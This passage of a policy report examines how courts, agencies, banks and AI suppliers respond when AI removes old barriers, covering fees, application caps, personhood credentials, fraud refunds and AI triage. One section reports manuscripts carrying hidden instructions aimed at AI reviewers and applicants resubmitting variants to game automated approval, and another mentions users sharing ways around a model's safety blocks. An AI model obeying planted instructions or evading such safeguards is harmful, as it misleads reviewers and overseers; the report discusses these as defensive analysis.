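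BVRLA's *FOS charging reforms reduce low quality complaints* reports that the ombudsman's review found the reforms struck the right balance between fairness, access to justice and the quality of complaints. Neither source is neutral, because the ombudsman was judging its own policy and BVRLA is a trade body whose members had complained about speculative claims.

The fee raised only £694,700 in its first year, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives one year on*. That equals about 2,800 full fees and would not pay for many extra staff, so the fee's main effect was to deter complaints. In April 2026 the ombudsman replaced the ten free cases with a £2,000 annual allowance, and the fee is now £260, according to BVRLA.

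### A cap that few applicants had reached

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, limited the number of applications instead. According to a policy notice from NIH (2025), AI had enabled some scientists to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead investigator. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially written.

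Applications kept rising. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives 55,418 applications for research project grants in 2024 and 62,592 in 2025, almost all of them submitted before the cap took effect. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 grant applications of all kinds for the May 2026 round, which the cap covered, and more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, with some deadlines still to come.

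The cap could never have reduced the total by much. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, 13 would send ten applications each and the rest would send one, for a total of 1,117. A cap of six would remove 52 of these. If one in ten of the other applicants then sent a second application, that would add 99.

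AI may not have caused the rise in applications either. NIH made a fifth fewer new awards in 2025, and the success rate for research project grants fell from 18.5% to 13%, which gave scientists a reason to apply more often. A government shutdown in late 2025 disrupted the schedule and may have moved some applications between rounds. Applications might have risen even more without the cap, but NIH has no comparable group of uncapped applicants to test this.

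A cap is still useful even if the total grows, because it stops one person from taking up a large share of the reviewers' time. But a colleague can submit the seventh application under their own name. A 2026 law on research grants for small businesses addresses a similar loophole. According to UIC's *NIH Updates* (2026), the limit it requires will also count applications from a company's affiliates.

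NIH has also cut the share of applications that its panels discuss in a typical meeting, from about half to between 30 and 35%. Applications in the middle third can still win funding without a discussion. NIH introduced this change to catch up after the shutdown and has kept it because of the number of applications.

FlowingData (2026) reports that the preprint website arXiv bans authors for one year if they submit careless AI-generated work. This raises *E*, the expected penalty in the inequality, while careful authors only have to spend time checking their work. Suppose a year's access is worth 50 hours of work to an author and moderators catch a fifth of papers with invented references. The expected penalty is then ten hours, while looking up the 44 references in a typical paper takes less than one hour. Bans failed at curl because people opened new accounts, but scientists are less likely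 to do this because they usually want credit under their own names.

### How governments have responded

Governments had responded in 56% of Schmitz's 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), added friction in 14 (17%) and redesigned the service in 13 (15%), with some overlap. The redesigns were all small changes, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is real. Many of the other responses were only guidance on using AI.

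Japanese authorities added friction by blocking some internet addresses from submitting comments to a public consultation. A Dutch reform instead stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests. This made the requests less profitable to send and did not impose a fee on the public.

Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to rely on friction because they can introduce it during a surge, whereas a new computer system can take years. They also think it will usually work, as it did in earlier surges. But one of the responses they say appeared to work, Australia's return to fees for information requests, never took effect.

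Australia's health minister, Mark Butler, had defended the fees by saying that anonymous requests were inundating the government. According to Region (2025), he was sure that many came from AI or bots, and said some might be linked to foreign powers. The bill would also have banned anonymous requests and made it easier to refuse others. The lower house passed it in November 2025, but opposition parties, independents and transparency groups objected. InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the bill on 5 March 2026 because it could not pass the Senate. In the Senate record published by OpenAustralia (2026), the government says it is still committed to reform.

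The minister's reasons support some parts of the bill better than others. A modest fee might stop someone from sending thousands of automated requests for fun, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service, which could pay the fee and find an Australian to put their name on the form. The fee might well stop a local reporter with no budget, or a pensioner who wants to know why the federal government approved a mine near their town.

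### Protecting people who can't afford the cost

The main objection to all these measures is that the same fee or requirement is hardest on people with the least money, time or mobility. A £50 fee might be an hour's pay for one person and a week's food for another. A disabled person may need a carer and suitable transport to attend an appointment that takes somebody else ten minutes. Such difficulties already deter these people more than others, so adding more could bring back the exclusion that AI has started to reduce. Schmitz and colleagues note that charging for welfare applications is illegal in many places.

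A fee also deters people who can't afford it, which the break-even inequality leaves out. Someone with a strong claim to £2,000 in unpaid benefits should be willing to pay a £100 fee to pursue it, but may not have the money.

One reply is to waive the fee for people on low incomes. Having to apply for the waiver adds another form, although an office that can see who receives benefits could grant it automatically. A larger problem is that a waiver can cancel the fee's effect. In German disputes over basic income support, nearly every claimant would qualify, so the fee would keep hardly anyone out of court.

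Refunds don't help people who can't afford to pay up front. The British ombudsman has partly solved this for claims companies. Since April 2026, most of them have paid only when a case closes. Refunds that depend on winning also punish honest people who lose. About a third of completed lawsuits against German job centres lead to a correction, so about two in three claimants would lose a deposit, and many of them probably had a reasonable case. A court could return the deposit unless the claim was frivolous, but deciding that would take up some of the judge's time that the deposit was meant to save.

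Making the first few submissions free seems the best of these replies. Most people rarely complain to an ombudsman or request government records, so they would never pay, while somebody who sends hundreds would. The allowance has to be tied to a real person or company, or people will open more accounts to get more free submissions.

But a free allowance doesn't help when a surge comes from many people who each submit one thing, and most people in Schmitz's cases acted in good faith. The ombudsman's fee worked because a few firms sent a large share of the complaints. If the next surge comes from customers who write their own complaints with a chatbot, that fee won't reduce it.

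## Direct checks, more capacity and legal duties

A flat fee costs an honest claimant as much as a dishonest one. An institution can instead check directly what it inferred from the old difficulty, such as who is calling or whether an applicant can do the job. It can also add enough capacity to handle the extra demand. Where neither is practical, a law can require a company that can prevent the harm to pay for it.

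### Checking who is calling

If the finance worker at Arup had contacted head office before making the transfers, the fraud would have failed. A call-back works however good the fake is, because the employee no longer has to judge a voice or a face. The employee must take the number from the company's records, not from the suspicious message, so that a criminal would need to take over the executive's real phone line. The check takes a few minutes, and a company can require it for every large payment. Exempting urgent requests from senior executives would defeat the purpose, since those are the ones fraudsters imitate.

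People can protect themselves in the same way from a caller who claims to be their bank, by hanging up and dialling the number on their card. Calling back doesn't help against romance-baiting, because the victim reaches the person they expect.

Families can agree on a code word, which a relative can give even when ringing from a stranger's phone. It helps only if people remember to ask for it while panicking, and hang up when the caller claims to have forgotten it. A question about a childhood pet is less secure, because software that compiles profiles may find the answer in the family's old posts.

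A cryptographic provenance mark can show where a photograph or recording came from. The camera uses a secret key to compute a signature from the picture, and anyone can check that signature with a matching public key. If somebody changes the picture, the check fails. But a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen that displays a fake, and a missing mark proves little because older cameras don't add one.

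Watermarks instead label what AI produces. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that people can alter the output to evade detection, or delete the watermarking step from the code of some freely available models. A campaign can also deceive people without any AI-generated content, by having thousands of fake accounts repost what real people wrote.

Some websites ask for a selfie with a driving licence. AI can now fake these pictures, and genuine ones put their owners at risk. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, reports on a breach allegedly traced to the company IDScan.net.

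With a government-issued digital identity, people don't need to send pictures, because software checks a signature on the record itself. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding it to the public services most exposed to surges. An office could then enforce a limit per person and fill in the details it already has, which would also save honest applicants some work. More than 100 jurisdictions have such a system, but their quality varies greatly.

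EU countries were supposed to offer residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app for official documents, by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. A Latvian official now expects the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

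### Proving that a user is a person

Many websites need to know that a visitor is a person who isn't also running a thousand other accounts, but they don't need the visitor's name. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for this purpose. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can link what that person does on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. The proposal relies on AI's inability, as of 2024, to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

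Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, describes how to build something close to this on top of the EU wallet. Nobody has deployed the design yet. It would work as follows:

1. **Show that an identity document exists.** A person's wallet proves to an issuer that it holds a valid state identity record. It doesn't pass on the person's name or date of birth, and it identifies itself by a pseudonym that it uses only with this issuer.
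2. **Get tokens signed blindly.** The person's browser invents some random numbers, disguises them and sends them to the issuer. The issuer signs up to a fixed number of them, *k*, without being able to read them.
3. **Remove the disguise.** The browser turns each result into a valid signature on the original number. These signed numbers are the tokens.
4. **Spend a token.** When a website asks for proof of personhood, the browser sends one token. The website checks the signature with the issuer's public key and makes sure that it has not seen the token before.
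5. **Start again.** After a set period the issuer changes its key. The old tokens stop working and the person asks for new ones.

The blind signature is the clever part, and small numbers are enough to show how it works. All the sums keep only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer's public key is 3 and its secret key is 7. To get the number 5 signed, the browser picks a random number, say 2, and sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. The issuer raises this to the power of its secret key, and 7⁷ leaves 28. The browser divides by its random number and gets 14. Anyone can confirm the signature with the public key, because 14³ leaves 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 or 14 when a website later receives them. (Real keys are hundreds of digits long.)

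The limit on tokens is also a limit on how many visitors one person can pretend to be. On a website that accepts several issuers, that number, *N*, satisfies:

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ + …

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received nearly 18 million automated comments. If it had required one token per comment, and a single issuer had given each person 20 tokens, submitting those comments would have required all the tokens of nearly 900,000 people.

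### Theft, rental, exclusion and powerful issuers

That calculation assumes each person has one pseudonym with the issuer. Under the current plans for the EU wallet, users can delete a pseudonym and create another, which would get them another 20 tokens. Porcelli acknowledges that the limit won't hold until wallets prevent this.

People can also rent out their credentials, as users of the earlier proof-of-personhood system Idena did. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the going rate for having someone open an account is about $12 to $15. A credential therefore works much like a fee, except that honest users pay nothing. It deters mass senders but not someone after a large prize.

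Someone who steals an unlocked phone may be able to use its owner's credential. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. Quick replacement also makes theft less rewarding, but if replacement is too easy, people can falsely report a loss to get a second credential.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. A credential based on such documents would exclude these people from any website that required it, and refugees might struggle to keep one.

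Whoever issues the underlying document has power over its holder. In Porcelli's design, a government that cancels someone's identity record can't take back the tokens that person already holds, but the person will get no more when the period ends. If the government also runs the issuer, it can learn who asks for tokens and how often, though not which websites they visit. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers so that none of them can shut a person out. But as the formula shows, each additional issuer raises the number of identities one person can have.

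Some issuers are private. World, a project that scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the project's move into checks for banks and for AI agents that act for verified people.

Even a perfect credential proves only that some person vouches for an account, and that person can let AI write every post. The credential also can't show which person is calling, so it would not have helped Sharon Brightwell decide whether the caller was her daughter.

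### Watching people do the work

Employers, teachers and editors need to know what somebody can do, which identity checks don't reveal. They can assign a small piece of the actual job, called a work sample, or ask questions to be answered aloud. The form of the test can matter a great deal. In biology, AI helped beginners far more on written tests than in the laboratory.

Supervision matters because applicants can use AI to complete an unsupervised test, just as they can use it to write a cover letter. A video call is not enough, since an applicant can read out answers from a chatbot or have somebody else take the call using a deepfake of the applicant's face. Supervised tests can still allow AI. If the job involves working with AI all day, a test without it measures the wrong skill, and the employer learns more by watching how an applicant uses it.

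These tests take a lot of time. By 2024 the average job on Freelancer.com attracted 63 applications, so a 20-minute conversation with every applicant would take 21 hours, for jobs that often pay less than $250. Employers have to reduce the number of applicants first, and a lottery may do this better than it sounds. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 applicants are strong, but the employer can no longer tell which ones from their letters. If the employer picks ten at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them is strong. A one-hour supervised task could then identify that person without taking an hour from each of the other 90 applicants.

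The lottery turns away most strong applicants for no reason, so it suits an employer with one vacancy better than a university with a thousand places. Spoken tests can be unfair to people who are nervous, deaf or working in a second language. For a programming job, a practical task would measure the relevant skill more fairly.

Courts could use the same method when a claimant answers a judge's question with another long AI-written text. At a hearing, the judge can ask the question again and wait for an answer. A hearing takes the judge's time, but reading the text does too.

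### Processing more claims

A public office that has to decide every claim can try to decide each one faster. Schmitz and colleagues suggest structured forms, in which applicants fill in short fields instead of writing a letter. A field for a date or an amount has no room for a long legal argument, and software can check it against existing records. But unusual cases don't fit into such fields either, so applicants need some way to explain them.

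An office can go further and automatically pay people whose income the tax authority already knows is below the limit. Nobody then needs to apply, so there can be no surge of applications. Automatic payment also reaches people who would never have claimed. But it requires departments to combine records they used to keep apart, which removes some of the practical obscurity that protected people from their government. Reforms on this scale often need new laws and can take years, so they are little help once a surge has begun.

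AI triage, in which software sorts incoming cases and perhaps decides the simple ones, is quicker to introduce, but the share of work it saves may be smaller than the share of cases it handles. The benefits office in the earlier example had enough staff for 60,000 claims a year and received 80,000. Suppose software decides 40% of these, all easy cases that take half the average time. That removes only 20% of the work. The remaining claims take as long as 64,000 average ones, so the backlog keeps growing.

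Some countries already use AI to screen claims, draft standard letters and decide routine cases. Most of the tools governments introduced in response to surges handle only one step, such as detecting fake medical certificates. Schmitz and colleagues say it is still hard to evaluate AI on government tasks, so claims that a tool is accurate deserve some scepticism.

In science publishing, software matched nearly all references automatically, but the models in a 2025 test missed most of the known errors in published papers. This suggests that triage is likely to work for facts such as a date of birth or an income, which software could probably confirm reliably. It is less likely to work for judging whether an illness prevents someone from working, which is more like looking for a flaw in an argument.

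The consequences of a mistake depend on what the office lets the software do. If it can reject claims and wrongly rejects 2% of 80,000 valid ones, 1,600 people lose £1,000 each, and those who find appeals hardest are the least likely to get the money back. If it can only approve claims and passes doubtful ones to an official, its mistakes cost the government money, but no claimant loses a payment unless an official has looked at the case. Laws in many countries restrict fully automated decisions and may rule out both versions.

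### When applicants use AI against the software

A system that approves claims automatically gives applicants a reason to find out what it approves. In science, Wang and colleagues report that some public manuscripts already contain hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers. They conclude that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate how reliable an AI reviewer is, because real authors can query it, learn how it responds and adapt.

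A claims company could get a claim past a benefits office by submitting slightly different versions until one is approved. An office with identity checks could limit how often each person applies. It could also have officials re-examine a random sample of approved claims, which would reveal new tricks even when the software flags nothing. The best protection is to base decisions on records the applicant can't edit, such as an employer's wage report, because rewording a claim doesn't change them.

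According to Wang and colleagues, such defences tend to move errors and work from one group to another. For instance, if a detector wrongly flags an author for using AI, the journal saves time but the author has to prove they didn't use it.

### Making payment firms refund victims

Before 2024, many British payment firms had little financial reason to stop customers from sending money to fraudsters. In 2023, firms that had signed a voluntary code reimbursed 68% of such losses by value, and most other firms reimbursed far less. The firm that received the money usually paid nothing, even though it provided the criminal's account.

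Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse people whom a fraudster tricked into making a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm and the receiving firm each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 from the reimbursement and can refuse customers who were not careful enough, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it hard to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a person's own accounts. Fraudsters still need mules' bank accounts, which is one of the bottlenecks that AI can't easily remove, and sharing the cost gives receiving firms a reason to act against those accounts.

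Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, compares the first year with 2023. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, meaning that the victim approved the transfer.)

| | 2023 or before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of this fraud | baseline | 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Fraudulent payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
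| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on payments abroad | £21 million a year | £60 million in 2025 |

The firms' total refunds stayed about the same, because they reimbursed a larger share of smaller losses.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics's evaluation has no control group and relies partly on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52 to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This is consistent with the rule having worked, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose under it. But unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, which would produce some of the same pattern. In interviews, firms also said the rule had prompted or sped up their investments, which strengthens the case that it reduced fraud.

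The comparison counts only scams that victims reported within six months, so it misses many investment and romance scams, which victims can take much longer to recognise. Cheap AI conversation may matter most in these scams.

Some fraud has probably moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Firms spent an extra £44 to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so a £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 to £29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for prevented scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracts the £39 million increase in losses abroad, treating all of it as caused by the rule. The result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Fraud might have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, in which case the true benefit is larger.

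PSR (2026) gives a higher reimbursement rate of 88%, or £316 million up to March 2026, because it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. They rejected only 3% on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care, so there is little sign that the promise of a refund has made people reckless. That could change as more people learn about the policy, which only 24% of consumers knew about in January 2025.

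Victims' chances of getting their money back still depend on where they bank. Individual firms reimbursed between 21% and 94% of losses, although the figures vary partly because firms record claims differently.

Many firms also began holding risky payments while checking them, which gives the customer time to phone a relative or the bank. Losses at one firm that introduced holds, warnings and closer monitoring were about half what it had forecast, but it is impossible to tell how much the holds contributed. After the rule, fraud made up about £116 of every £1 million sent. A bank that held everything would delay more than £8,000 of honest payments for each fraudulent pound, so it has to hold only the riskiest ones. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the extra friction had reduced people's use of bank transfers.

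Much of this fraud starts on social media or by phone, but technology and telecoms firms pay no share of the refunds. The PSR says these firms must help too, and it plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use.

### What an AI supplier can hold back

AI companies can act earlier by training models to refuse, checking who their users are or releasing a model to a few organisations first. Anthropic did all three in 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April and expanded the group to 150 in June. It then released two versions of a successor, which Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) describes as one model with a safety switch. Anyone can use Fable 5, but it may block questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model. Approved users get Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

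Anthropic says Fable 5 passes requests to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that some of those requests are harmless. It also stores all prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. This overrides agreements with some companies that had paid for a service that stored nothing. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that Anthropic decides what risk is acceptable for security teams around the world without real public oversight. Forrester also expects those teams to share ways around the blocks, although Anthropic's testing found no method that worked universally.

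Holding back one model helps only until an attacker can get something equally capable elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which gives a rough idea of how long that takes. If rivals kept to the trend, they would have matched the April model around November 2026, or any time between July 2026 and May 2027 given the uncertainty. Rivals may fall behind the trend or restrict their models too. But once somebody publishes a comparable model that people can run on their own computers, nobody can block questions, check users or withdraw it.

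Seven months is long enough to fix and update a browser several times, but it may be too short for a hospital device that is updated only during planned maintenance, or for a small program whose developer ignores reports. In biology there is no patch to install, so a delay helps only if governments use it to strengthen other barriers, such as controls on materials.

Refusals have a similar limit, because a determined wrongdoer can switch to a model that doesn't refuse. But refusals can still stop people who act on impulse or don't know where else to look.

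### Choosing between the replacements

| | Direct checks | More capacity | Legal duties and supplier limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for a code word, years for the EU wallet | AI tools are fairly quick, redesign can take years | The UK rule took effect ten months after regulators finalised it |
| Main cost | Time spent checking or examining people | Staff, software and more successful claims | Prevention and administration at firms |
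| Fairness | Can exclude people without documents or a phone | Helps people with good claims, unless software wrongly rejects them | Refunds differ between firms, and suppliers choose who gets access |
| Privacy | Stored ID scans can leak, blind tokens reveal little | Automatic payment requires combined records | Banks monitor payments, and AI suppliers store prompts |
| Resistance to better AI | Good for secret keys and known numbers, poor for voices and faces | Poor if software judges text that applicants can keep rewriting | Good for refunds, poor for limits on a single model |

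One advantage of the duty to refund victims, which the table doesn't show, is that it lets firms decide how to prevent fraud. A rule that required a particular test would become outdated when scammers switched from cloned voices to something new, but firms that still had to pay refunds would have a reason to change their controls. However, this kind of duty needs a company that handles the harmful step and has money, and there is no such company between a claimant using a chatbot and the court.

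### Barriers that should stay down

Sometimes it is best not to replace a lost barrier. Surden's principle of least constraint implies that a new barrier should target harmful conduct, and filing a complaint or applying for a benefit isn't harmful. For example, making it difficult again to sue German job centres would shorten the queue partly by leaving wrong decisions in place.

One way to decide is to look at how the additional attempts turn out. If they succeed about as often as the earlier ones, the old difficulty was turning away good and bad cases alike. Early figures on settlements in American federal courts suggest this. At curl, the share of security reports that were valid recovered to its earlier level even as the number of reports grew, so the project needed help handling reports more than it needed a filter.

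Websites face a similar choice. A forum could demand a personhood credential from every reader, but that would exclude people without documents and worry people who fear surveillance. Adler and colleagues think credentials are less likely to exclude people if websites require them only for additional features. The forum could let anyone read and ask for a credential only when someone votes in a poll, where one person with a thousand accounts can distort the result.

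Not restoring a barrier still costs money, and some people may lose out. In the invented benefits office, where 60,000 of the 100,000 entitled people claimed their £1,000, the cost would rise from £60 million to £100 million if everyone claimed. A government that can't afford this could keep to the old budget by paying all 100,000 people £600. The original 60,000 claimants would each lose £400 and have good reason to object. But legislators would have to propose and defend that cut, whereas nobody had voted for the old arrangement that left 40,000 entitled people with nothing.
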